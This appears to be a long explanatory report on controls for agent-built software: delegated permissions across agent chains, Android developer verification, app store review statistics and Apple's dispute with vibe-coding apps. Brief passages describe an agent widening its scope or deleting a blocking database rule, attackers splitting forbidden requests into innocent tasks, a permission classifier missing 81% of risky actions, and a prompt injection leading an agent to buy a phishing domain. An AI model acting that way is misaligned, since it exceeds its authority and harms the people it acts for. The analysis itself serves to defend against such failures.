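Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. If each one passes on its full permissions, an agent assigned to find an open appointment slot could gain access to the manager's mailbox. Under the usual remedy, which Otsuka and colleagues describe, each delegation may narrow the permissions but never widen them.

Suppose the manager can read and change everything in the clinic's systems, and asks an assistant to reschedule a patient:

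1. She allows the assistant to read and move this week's appointments until Friday.
2. The assistant asks a scheduling agent to find a free hour, and lets it read Thursday's appointments for ten minutes.
3. The scheduling agent asks an outside service to compare the physiotherapists' calendars, and lets it see which hours are busy, without patients' names, for a single request.

If P₀ is the set of things the manager may do, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the permissions granted in these steps, the rule is P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, so no step can add a permission that the previous set lacks. If the scheduling agent tries to delete an appointment, the database should reject the request, even though the manager could delete it herself. If she cancels the assistant's permission, the permissions that depend on it should end too.

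OAuth handles a single delegation well. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it can't follow authority through a longer chain of delegations, and no standard for checking such chains is in use. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) surveys several proposals. In one, by Prakash, each agent adds an entry to a chain of tokens that nobody can shorten or rewrite. Prakash's software rejected all 600 attacks in a test and checked a token in 0.049 milliseconds, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Getting thousands of services to accept the same tokens will be much harder.

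*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, identifies delegated authority and agents' own identities as open problems. For example, an agent may switch between its own credentials and a user's authority, and current systems have trouble tracking which it is using. The paper proposes "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which an agent acts openly for a user instead of impersonating them. It also advises companies to manage agents as identities in their own right and developers to build on existing standards.

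Otsuka and colleagues object that the proposals rely on a consent method that can't keep up with autonomous agents. The clinic's manager would soon stop reading the requests if she got 300 a day. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that what developers had implemented still didn't match what people expect of agents.

Token expiry is also a weaker safeguard when agents are fast. If a service doesn't check for revocation, an agent can keep acting after someone cancels its permission, until its token expires. At five actions a second, an agent with an hour left could take 18,000 more actions. Tallam describes a proposal by Parakhin to make agents renew their authority after a fixed number of actions. With a limit of 50, the agent could take at most 50 more, however fast it worked.

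The controls discussed here are at very different stages. The release dates come from Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* (2026) and HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026).

| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | A standard since 2012, in general use |
| Google's verification of applications | In force, with exemptions |
| Microsoft's administrator approval for mail | The default since late 2025 for organisations on Microsoft's standard policy |
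| SPIFFE | In production use |
| Google Cloud's agent identities | Generally available since April 22, 2026; the service that manages their credentials for outside tools since August 22 |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Generally available since May 1, 2026, with some setup tools still in preview |
| OpenID Foundation's 2025 proposals | Recommendations, not a finished standard |
| Tokens for longer chains of delegation | Research proposals and drafts |

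### Harm within the permissions

The tool needs permission to send mail, and that permission covers both a correct reminder and 3,000 false cancellations. Similarly, Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a rule that lets an agent reach a payment service doesn't determine which payments it may make. A limit on the number of messages would help only if the platform set it low enough for a clinic this small.

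An AI model could judge each action instead. Tallam cites a test, using deliberately ambiguous cases, in which Claude Code's permission system let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Ordinary requests are presumably easier to judge, but a model's judgement can't replace a fixed limit.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination, which checking each one separately wouldn't catch. One of the clinic's agents might be allowed to see patients' names and appointment times, and another to see which physiotherapist works when and what they specialise in. Together they could reveal that a particular patient is having treatment for incontinence. Tallam reports an experiment in which attackers split forbidden requests into innocent-looking tasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

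Consent is weak protection when people don't understand what they are approving. The manager wants the tool to read patients' cancellations, but `gmail.readonly` lets it read her whole mailbox, including her emails with the clinic's accountant. Google tells developers to request the narrowest scope that works, but Gmail has no scope for "replies to reminders". An agent that keeps getting permission errors may also request a broader scope, just as it might delete a database rule that blocks it. The clinic could send reminders from a separate address and connect the tool only to that mailbox. This would limit the tool far more effectively than a longer explanation on the consent page.

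None of this affects software that doesn't need data from elsewhere. The open databases that UpGuard found belonged to the applications themselves, so there was no permission request for an identity platform to refuse. A fake bank page doesn't need access to anyone's Google account, because its victims type in their card numbers.

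## Verifying the people who publish software

A host might not need to inspect every page for signs of a fake bank if it knew who had published each one and could hold that person responsible. Developer verification means confirming the legal identity of whoever publishes an application. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025), a vice-president at Google, compares it to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google is now extending developer verification to almost all Android apps.

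Verifying publishers' names could deter some from publishing harmful software, because victims could sue them and police could find them. But this deterrent is weak if the publisher lives in a country whose police don't pursue fraud against foreigners.

A name also links offences that would otherwise look unrelated. *Android Developer Verification Discourse*, by agnostic-apollo, who helps develop the command-line app Termux, quotes a video in which Google's Raz Lev says that criminals open thousands or even hundreds of thousands of developer accounts. At Google's $25 registration fee, 10,000 accounts would cost $250,000 and require 10,000 sets of convincing identity documents. Criminals could use stolen identities or pay other people for theirs. Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025) reports that malware authors often try to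 buy existing developers' accounts. Google holds an account's owner responsible for whatever appears under it, and says it has trained staff to spot false submissions, including AI-generated ones.

The third benefit is that a ban can last, because the banned person can't open another account under a new name. For this to work, the platform has to stop everyone from publishing anonymously, including people with good reasons to hide, such as the maker of an app for dissidents. Google accepts that such reasons exist and promises not to publish developers' details, but Android Authority notes that Google didn't promise to withhold them from governments.

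Verification works better against fraud when somebody notices the harm quickly. Suppose a criminal pays $225 for a rented identity and the registration fee. If a fake banking app takes in $5,000 before Google blocks it, the criminal can afford to rent another identity. If Google blocks the app after it has taken in $100, the criminal loses money every time. Verification can't completely replace inspection, because somebody still has to recognise the first bad app. Once that happens, verification means the criminal needs a new identity to publish another.

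Having to give her name wouldn't deter a careless maker like the clinic's manager, since she doesn't know that her appointment book is open. But a confirmed address would give the platform a better chance of reaching her with a warning.

### What Google registers and what the phone checks

Google has required identity checks on its own store, Google Play, since 2023. The new rule will eventually cover apps from other stores and from websites. It applies to certified Android devices, which Google has approved to come with its own apps.

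Suppose the clinic's manager asks her agent to turn the booking tool into an Android app for all 3,000 patients. She would need a full developer account, which costs $25 and requires government ID. If she registered the clinic as an organisation, she would also need a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that Google's *Frequently asked questions* says can take up to 28 days to arrive.

She, or the agent, would then register the app's package name, such as `com.example.clinic`, and the fingerprint of its signing key, a secret that a developer uses to mark an app as their own. According to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, if the package name is already in use, the developer is asked to prove ownership by signing a test app that contains a snippet of text from Google. The developer doesn't hand over the key or submit the real app for inspection.

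When a patient installs the app, Android sends the package name and the key's fingerprint to a service on the phone called Android Developer Verifier. The service checks whether a verified developer has registered that combination, and Android uses the result to allow or block the installation. The service stores results for popular apps, and a store can supply a signed token with the download, so the phone doesn't always need an internet connection. If Google has caught a developer distributing malware, phones can refuse to install anything that developer has registered, for a period Google hasn't specified.

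The check identifies a signing key, which people other than the developer may also have. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) points out that anyone who gets hold of a leaked key can release forged apps under the developer's signing identity. The Termux team deliberately publishes the private key for its test builds so that volunteers can make compatible versions, so a signature made with that key doesn't show who signed the app. The last major release has been downloaded more than 3 million times, according to agnostic-apollo.

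Only the full account requires ID, and Google has left several other routes open for developers who don't verify their identity:

| Route | What the developer gives Google | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | ID and $25 | None on the number of users |
| Limited account, for students and hobbyists | An email address | 50 devices |
| Delayed installation | Nothing | Each user must first change a setting, which takes a day |
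| Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer's tool | Nothing | Too technical for most users |
| Phones managed by an employer | Nothing | The employer's administrator vets the apps |

Google originally set the limit for a limited account at 20 devices. Each user sends the developer an identifier from their phone, and the developer enters it in Google's console. This would suit a family or a small class, but the clinic's patients would reach the limit almost immediately.

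To use the delayed route, people turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They then confirm their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and can allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay protects against scammers who phone victims and hurry them into installing an app. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote connection, and the wait gives the victim a day to think or ask a relative. None of this requires Google to know who made the app, so the delay might prevent some scams that an identity check would miss.

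### Google's evidence and the start in four countries

Google's best-known argument for the policy is that it finds far more malware from sideloading (installing apps from outside an official store, here from the internet) than on Google Play. Frey reported that Google had found over 50 times more, and Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90. But Google also reviews and scans the apps on its store, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from knowing the developers' names. The increase could have happened because verification on Google Play drove criminals to sideloading, but better scanning or a different way of counting could also explain it.

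Lev offered more direct evidence, a "double digit reduction in bad actor activity" on Google Play after verification began there. Lev didn't remember the exact number, so it could be anything from 10% to 99%, and it doesn't measure how many bad actors moved elsewhere. Verification hasn't removed the problem, since Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) objects that malware still reaches millions of people through Google's own store.

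The new rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), it began with seven stores: Google Play and those run by Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google had planned to cover all apps in the four countries from that date, but it left out sideloaded apps and other stores for now. So the first phase doesn't cover the source where Google says most of the malware is.

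Because the rule starts in only four countries, researchers should still be able to measure some of its effect by comparing the change there with the change over the same period in similar countries without the rule. Suppose malware cases from the participating stores fell from 100 to 70 per million phones in the four countries, and from 50 to 45 elsewhere, a 10% drop. If cases in the four countries would also have fallen by about 10% without the rule, to 90, then the rule would have prevented about 20 cases per million, not 30.

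The comparison could overstate or understate the benefit. Google chose these countries because fraudulent apps had hit them especially hard, and fraud at its peak may fall without any new rule. Their banks and police are probably also trying other remedies. Criminals who publish the same app worldwide may give up everywhere, which would make the comparison countries safer too and hide part of the benefit. Google Play already checked identities, so any large change should appear in the other six stores. Researchers would need to count sideloaded malware separately, because a rise there could cancel out a fall in the stores.

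Nobody appears to have published such results yet. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, according to Google, developers have registered millions of apps, which account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. These figures show that most users won't notice the rule, but not that it makes them safer. There isn't much time left for a clean comparison, because the rule will extend to the seven stores in every country from January 2027 and then, over several months, to every other source.

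### The objections of F-Droid and Keep Android Open

F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps, has a practical problem with the policy as well as a principled one. It normally builds each app from the developer's source code and signs it with a key that only F-Droid holds. When agnostic-apollo checked, developers had signed only about 700 of roughly 8,000 apps themselves. The developers of the other apps can't pass Google's ownership test because they don't have the key.

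F-Droid could register the apps in its own name, but then a single malicious app might lead Google to block all of them. Registering them could also take package names away from their developers. If two developers use the same package name, Google gives priority to the one whose key accounts for more than half of known installs. For many apps that would be F-Droid, and the original developer would have to choose another name to distribute the app elsewhere. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the project said on its blog that it can't take over apps' identities by registering them itself, or force volunteers to register with Google. Ticong (2025), in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, quotes F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux's warning that the rule would create a "choke point".

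Google has since published instructions for open-source stores, along with software that lets a store register apps with a developer's permission. That may solve the problem with keys, but it doesn't help a volunteer who refuses to give Google their name.

F-Droid checks the code instead of the person. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) explains that F-Droid's server scans an app's source code before building it and stops if the code breaks F-Droid's rules. This protects anonymous developers, but it requires the source code, so it would be hard to apply to the clinic's app if the manager didn't want to publish its code. A scan can also miss well-hidden malware.

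Keep Android Open, a campaign against the policy, argues in *Your phone is about to stop being yours* that malware authors can register while independent developers and dissidents often can't. Any criminal with a convincing false identity can indeed register. But the campaign overstates its case when it says every unregistered app will be blocked with "no opt-out", since the same page lists the steps of the delayed route. Its better argument is that Google delivers this route through Google Play Services, which it can update without a new version of Android. Google could therefore lengthen the delay or remove the route without giving phone owners a say.

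The rule also excludes some people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Google can't legally do business with developers in sanctioned countries, so those developers can't verify their identity. Google won't run the check on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, so a developer there can still distribute an app to people in the same country, but a relative who has moved abroad would have to use the delayed route to install it.

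### Identity checks at cloud and hosting companies

Android can apply one rule to many app stores because the phone checks who published each app. Web applications have no equivalent step, since a browser opens a clinic's booking page without checking who published it. The host or app builder would have to check identities when customers sign up, and its bans would cover only its own service. Someone banned from Lovable could go to Replit unless the two companies shared their records.

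In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) describes the proposal as a way to detect and prevent foreign cyberattacks. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains that each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers, suited to its risks, and that the rule would also cover foreign resellers. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for such checks.) To find out which customers are foreign, a provider would have to ask all of them something about who they are.

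According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would cover services on which customers can run software they choose, including managed services. That wording might include a host like Vercel as well as Amazon Web Services. It is less clear who would have to verify a Lovable customer whose application runs on machines Lovable rents from another company.

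The proposal's legal basis has weakened since then. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and a 2023 order on AI, which has been revoked. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but the entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

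Without such a rule, hosts and app builders typically ask a new customer only for an email address or a Google or GitHub sign-in, plus a payment card for a paid plan. The card provides some connection to a real person, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, but criminals also use stolen cards. Free plans that don't require a card lack this connection.

Hosts could borrow Google's idea of a limited account. An app builder might let anyone share an application with 50 invited people, and ask for ID only when the owner wanted to open it to strangers. Phishing depends on reaching strangers, so the maker of a phishing page would have to provide ID or use another host. However, the bakery would also need ID to publish its price list, and every host would have to store its customers' documents. Storing them is a real risk, because one of the open databases that UpGuard found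 contained details from identity documents.

### Accounts opened by agents

Until recently, a person normally had to open the hosting account even if an agent did everything else. Cloudflare (2026) changed this on April 30, when it began letting agents open accounts, start paid subscriptions, buy domain names and deploy applications for their users. Cloudflare designed the arrangement with Stripe, a payments company, and it works roughly like this:

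1. The user signs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build and put online.
2. The agent searches a catalogue of hosting and other services.
3. Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address matches an existing Cloudflare account, the agent asks for access to it through OAuth. Otherwise Cloudflare creates an account.
4. Stripe supplies a payment token, so the agent can pay without seeing the card number.
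5. The agent buys a domain and deploys the application.

Neowin reports that the process takes a few minutes and that agents can spend up to $100 a month with each provider unless the user raises the limit. Vercel and Neon also take part in the service, called Stripe Projects. On Stripe's page for the service, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, praises the lack of "any manual steps in between" the agent's command and a deployed app.

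The account belongs to the user, not the agent. According to PixelMind AI's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Open Accounts and Deploy Apps*, a human only has to accept the terms of service. That person is therefore the obvious one to hold responsible for the result, even if they never saw the application or chose its address. An agent cannot be fined, but its workload identity, if the companies recorded it, would help an investigator find out whether the user or the agent had acted.

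When Stripe vouches for a user, the reliability of that assurance depends on how much Stripe knows about them. A business that takes payments through Stripe has more to lose than someone who signed up yesterday with a new email address, and Cloudflare would need to know which kind of user it had. This will matter more if other companies start vouching for users too. According to InfoQ (2026), any platform with signed-in users can take this role, including one that supplies coding agents, and can open a Cloudflare account for a user with a single request. A careless platform could then vouch for thousands of people it had never checked. A banned user might also return through a different platform with another email address, unless the platforms passed on an identifier that stayed the same for each person.

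Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show whether the user wanted what the agent did. InfoQ cites the developer Patrick Hughes, who worries that an agent with vague instructions might buy `acme-corp.io` when the user meant `acme.io`. If the wrong name resembled another business's, Cloudflare would see a genuine customer with what looked like a phishing address. An attacker could cause this deliberately by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads, as in the support-ticket attack Willison described. The fake page would then go online in an innocent person's name, and a $100 spending limit would more than cover the cost.

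Before the agent buys a domain, the platform could show the user the exact address and ask for approval. This would take a few seconds, and people are much better at recognising the name of their own business than at reading code.

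## What app store review has caught and missed

App stores combine most of the controls discussed so far. They check who developers are, require signed code, scan it, have people test it and remove apps that cause trouble later. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and says it reviews every app there, so it has a long record of checking software before release. Apple also makes the phones, an advantage that no web host has.

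### How an app gets onto an iPhone

Suppose the clinic's manager wants an iPhone version of her booking tool. The process goes roughly like this:

1. She enrols in Apple's developer programme. Apple can refuse her, as it refused more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).
2. Her agent builds the app and signs it with a certificate from Apple. The signature links the app to her account and stops working if anyone alters the file.
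3. She submits the finished app with a description of its features. Because patients have to sign in, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require her to supply a demo account and to keep the app's server running during the review.
4. Automated systems scan the app for malware, compare it with other apps and, if it is an update, flag suspicious changes.
5. A reviewer tries the app and approves or rejects it. After a rejection, she can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal.
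6. Apple releases the app. Every update has to go through review again.
7. Apple can remove the app later, or close her account.

Avoiding this process is hard because an iPhone normally won't run software without a signature that Apple recognises. People can still install apps on their own phones if they made them, and developers can share an app with a small group. Developers in the European Union can also use other stores or their own websites, and those in Japan can use other stores, but Apple still checks these apps against a shorter set of rules.

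In May 2026 Apple said it had blocked 2.9 million attempts in the previous month to install or open apps from outside the permitted channels. This shows that the phone enforces the store's decisions, but not how much harm Apple prevented, since the figure could include pirated copies of harmless games and repeated attempts by the same person.

Google Play also verifies developers' identities and reviews and scans their apps. The main difference from Apple is that Android lets people install apps from elsewhere. A rejection by Apple keeps an app off most iPhones, but if Google Play rejects the clinic's app, the manager can still put the same file on her website. Google's new developer verification will make that harder for developers who don't register.

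### What Apple's figures count

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. These figures count every submission of an app separately. If the clinic's app is rejected twice and then approved, it adds three to the submissions and two to the rejections, and patients still get the app. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection.

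Reviewers rejected 1,354,418 submissions for breaking rules in the "performance" section of the guidelines, the most common reason for rejection. Much of that section is about quality, and an app can fail because it crashes, still has placeholder text or comes with misleading screenshots. But the section also bans hidden features, so the total includes some attempted fraud.

Rules in the "safety" section accounted for 151,159 rejections, about 7% of rejected submissions. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a later statement by Apple that it had "prevented over 150K apps with safety issues from reaching customers". This appears to be the same number, but counting apps instead of submissions. Apple's statement would be right only if no app was rejected twice and none was fixed and approved.

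The figures for the previous year come from Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | Over 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | Over 1.9 million | 2.1 million |
| Rejected for privacy violations | 400,000 | Over 443,000 |
| Rejected for hidden or undocumented features | Over 43,000 | Over 22,000 |
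| Apps removed for changing after approval | Over 17,000 | Nearly 59,000 |
| Developer accounts closed over fraud | Over 146,000 | 193,000 |

The most revealing row covers apps that changed after approval. In a bait-and-switch, a developer gets a puzzle or a calculator approved and then turns it into a tool for financial fraud. Apple's first review missed all 59,000 of the apps removed for this, and its later monitoring caught them. How much those removals helped depends on how long the apps were available and how many people they cheated, but Apple's announcement gives neither figure.

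Removals of this kind more than tripled in a year, while rejections for hidden features fell by about half. These figures are consistent with criminals having become better at hiding things from reviewers, but also with Apple having put more effort into monitoring approved apps or having changed how it sorts cases.

A count of rejections can't show what share of harmful apps Apple catches, because nobody knows how many are submitted. Stopping 1,000 fraudulent apps would mean catching about 91% of them if criminals had submitted 1,100, but only 10% if they had submitted 10,000. The count could also understate the benefit of review, because some criminals presumably never submit apps they expect Apple to reject.

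### Faults in approved apps

Examining apps that have already passed review is the better test. Researchers at Cybernews, a security research firm, analysed the code of 156,080 iPhone apps, about 8% of those available. Knutsson (Fox News, 2026) reports that 71% of the apps contained at least one "secret", such as a password or an API key, with an average of about five per app.

The 71% figure probably overstates the danger. The most common secrets were Google-related keys, and some keys are meant to be public, like the ones Supabase sends to every browser. Cybernews also found secret keys for the payment company Stripe, which are much more serious because a thief could use them to issue refunds or move money.

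Its findings on open databases are easier to interpret. The apps contained more than 51,000 links to databases on Firebase, a Google service similar to Supabase. Over 2,200 of these, or about 4%, required no authentication and exposed nearly 20 million user records. The researchers also found 836 cloud storage areas, containing 76 billion files, that were fully open to the public.

UpGuard searched websites that used Supabase and found readable tables at a rate of a little over 5%. The difference from the 4% found in the app study isn't meaningful, because the two studies used different methods. Apple had approved the apps, while the websites needed no approval, but the results give no sign that review made much difference to this fault.

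A reviewer who signs in to the clinic's app with the demo account sees an invented patient with an invented appointment, and everything looks fine. To find the exposed appointment records, the reviewer would have to query the database as an outsider. Apple's guidelines require appropriate security for users' data, but Knutsson says the review doesn't search code for hidden secrets, and an app that behaves normally can pass. Apple didn't respond to his request for comment.

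In January 2026, the security firm CovertLabs identified 198 iPhone apps that were exposing user data and listed them in a repository called Firehound. The worst known case was Chat & Ask AI, which exposed chat histories, phone numbers and email addresses linked to millions of users. CovertLabs restricted access to the details to give developers time to fix the faults. The apps aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such leaks are, but they show that an app can pass review and become popular even though anyone can read its users' conversations.

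These are all careless apps. Review has also missed apps that are harmful on purpose, even though a person can often recognise those by using them. Examples include "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs without their consent. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* reports that in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 of them on the App Store and 47 on Google Play by searching for words like "nudify" and "undress". Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, describes a follow-up in April, which found that Apple's own search suggestions and advertisements led users to such apps.

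According to eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*, the apps in the April search had earned more than $122 million across the two stores. Both stores ban nudify apps, and Aquino (2026) restated Google Play's ban in August in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. Some of these apps may have revealed what they could do only after approval, but that doesn't explain why they stayed in the stores when a one-word search could find them.

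For ordinary malware, the most relevant comparison is between official stores and other sources. Google's 90-to-1 ratio is one such comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to review rather than identity checks.

### More than twice as many submissions

Apple's reviewers handled nearly 150,000 submissions a week in 2024, and the 2025 total works out to about 175,000 a week. In October 2026 Apple said the weekly average over the previous 12 weeks had been 378,000, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026).

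*App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that new releases doubled in the first half of the year while downloads rose by just 2%. Apple attributes the surge in releases to AI development tools, but users don't seem to want many of the resulting apps. Apple therefore has to do far more reviewing for roughly the same amount of use.

It reported an average review time of 1.5 days, or 14 hours for minor updates. Several small and medium-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks. One had five apps in Apple's queue for over a week, though Google Play had approved all five within 24 hours. On the Apple Developer Forums' *App Review* page, one developer described waiting 13 days, though Apple had twice agreed to speed up the review. The maker of a Christmas app worried that it would still be in the queue when the season ended.

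Apple's average and the developers' complaints can both be true. Suppose 90% of submissions are minor updates that take 14 hours and the other 10% are new apps that take ten days. The average is then about 1.5 days, which matches the figure Apple reported. The 90% is invented, but Apple said that it prioritizes updates and that some new apps take longer. A studio with a well-established game had noticed no change. Developers with complaints are also more likely to talk to a journalist than those whose apps were approved quickly, so we can't tell from the complaints how common long waits are.

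Apple has also expanded its use of automation. In 2025 it said that a member of its review team vetted every app before release. A year later, it described AI systems that help reviewers "focus their expertise where it matters most". This is a sensible response to a long queue, but reviewers probably spend less time on a typical app as a result. One studio complained of seemingly automated rejections based on false conclusions, including games flagged as copies because of their generic style. Google Play may approve apps quickly because it is efficient or because it looks less closely.

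Stricter rules can also shorten the review queue by discouraging submissions. In June 2026, Apple raised the standard for new apps and threatened to expel repeat offenders, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). In *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, Burkhardt (2026) welcomes the higher standard but doubts that it is enough when most iPhone developers have only one real way to distribute an app.

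### Code written after the review

Apps that build other software create a different problem for Apple, because they produce new code after Apple has reviewed them. Under Apple's guideline 2.5.2, apps may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality".

Without this rule, review would be easy to defeat. A developer could submit a harmless drawing app that can fetch and run code. The day after approval, the app could fetch a fake bank sign-in page. The file that Apple approved would be unchanged, its signature would still be valid, and Apple would have no update to review. A legitimate app-building service also runs new code inside an approved app whenever a customer asks for a booking tool and tries it out in the service's own app.

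Apple's restriction on running downloaded code has exceptions. Educational apps can run it if users can see and edit all of it. Apple's developer licence permits some downloaded code if it doesn't change the app's primary purpose. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* notes that apps can also offer "mini apps" and game emulators if the embedded software follows the store's rules. The maker of an app-building tool could argue that running newly written software is the tool's primary purpose.

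#### Anything, Replit and Vibecode

Anything, an app builder whose iPhone app launched in November 2025, let people create and preview apps on their phones. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026) reports that Apple approved the app but began blocking its updates in December. In 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*, the company says Apple rejected all four technical solutions it tried. One would have shown previews in a web browser instead of inside the app. Apple refused that update and removed Anything from the store on March 26, 2026.

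The company responded by launching a version that let people build apps by text message. Its iPhone app returned on April 3, and the company celebrated with a weekend competition. AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store* reports that the app had been removed again by April 6. The company then said its next step would be a desktop program for previews.

Apple was blocking updates to Replit and another app builder, Vibecode, over the same period. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, citing The Information, Replit expected Apple to approve its update if its app opened generated apps in an external browser. Reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its update if the app stopped making software for Apple devices. Without updates, Replit fell from first to third among the App Store's free developer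 tools, which it blamed partly on Apple.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that the app downloaded new code after approval. iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026) reports that he was prepared to prove this in court but would rather cooperate. On May 15 he announced that Replit and Apple had "worked things out" and that Replit had published its first update in four months. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company explained what had changed.

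#### Security or self-interest

Apple says it has no rule against vibe coding and is applying a long-standing rule. Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apple described the blocked apps as a security risk that it couldn't properly review. The concern is reasonable, because a reviewer can check an app builder's own buttons and menus but not the software that customers will later ask it to make.

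Critics point out that Apple also has money at stake. It takes a commission on many App Store sales, and people who build their own apps may buy fewer from the store. App-building tools also compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, to which Apple has been adding AI features. Masad suspects that the real problem was a feature, introduced in December 2025, that let Replit's customers build and release iPhone apps from their phones.

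Some of Apple's decisions are hard to explain on security grounds. The blog post *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* asks why Apple approved the apps and blocked only their updates if the rule is so old. It also cites a report that Apple hadn't imposed the same limits on Vercel's v0. Replit expected browser previews to satisfy Apple, but Apple refused them from Anything. AIChief's *How vibe coding app Anything is mounting a comeback* quotes an email in which Apple objected that Anything "markets itself as a mobile app builder for iPhone", which has little to do with whether the app runs unreviewed code.

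Lovable's case complicates both sides' arguments. Apple let it release an iPhone app in April 2026, in the middle of the dispute. 9to5Mac's *Vibe coding platform Lovable now available for iPhone* explains that Lovable's app makes web apps. If Apple only wanted to protect its commission, it would have had the most reason to block Lovable, because web apps don't pass through the App Store. Security is also a reason to treat web apps differently from iPhone apps, since a web page in a browser can use fewer of a phone's functions. But Lovable isn't a rival to Xcode in the way that Anything is.

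9to5Mac suggests that Apple accepts apps that help people build other apps, but not apps that run the resulting software without review. This explanation fits most of the decisions, but not Apple's refusal of Anything's browser preview. Apple probably had both motives, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered because Apple makes these decisions in private and seldom explains them.

The dispute ended without a clear public rule. Replit and Lovable both have Apple-approved apps. Digital Today reported in late April that Anything had returned after making changes, although that may refer to its brief return at the start of the month. Apple next revised its guidelines in October and didn't list guideline 2.5.2 among the changes.

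### The October 2026 rules

On October 16, Apple published a new guideline, 2.5.19, which prohibits developers from misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it, for example by adding features that weren't in the submitted version. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer. Apple explains the guideline on a developer news page headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

Apple calls the new text a clarification, and the ban on hidden features did already exist under a different guideline number. It makes violations easier to name, but it doesn't help reviewers find them. An app could still work as a calculator during review and turn into a nudify app three weeks later.

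Two other changes may matter more. Apps that host users' content must now prevent non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, so a developer can break the rules without having hidden anything. Apple also said it would block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation from alternative distribution as well as from its own store, which it can do only because it controls what the phone will install.

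### Where the comparison with web hosts fails

The clinic's original booking tool runs in a browser, and Apple never reviewed it. Apple's guidelines recommend this route to developers who don't like the store's rules: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." If a web host rejected the tool, the manager's agent could try one of many others that afternoon. An App Store rejection is harder to get around because, in most countries, iPhone developers have no other store to try.

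Timing is another obstacle. Developers release phone apps in distinct versions, which can wait in a queue, but an agent may change a web application a dozen times in a day. If each change had to wait 14 hours for approval, Apple's average for minor updates, before the agent could start the next, twelve changes would take a week. There are also more applications to review. Lovable's users alone were starting about a million projects a week in June, well over twice the number of submissions that Apple now struggles to review. Hosts therefore can't have people review every version, though they could still use human review for the few cases that automated checks find suspicious.

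Hosts have a partial advantage over app stores because much of a modern application runs on their servers, where it can change without any update to the app on the phone. Apple's reviewer sees the screens and a demo account but not the server, which is why approved apps could use thousands of open databases. A database provider such as Supabase can check in a fraction of a second whether a table has access rules, and can repeat the check every day. For careless software, a fairly simple test on the server should catch more than an expert review of the screens.

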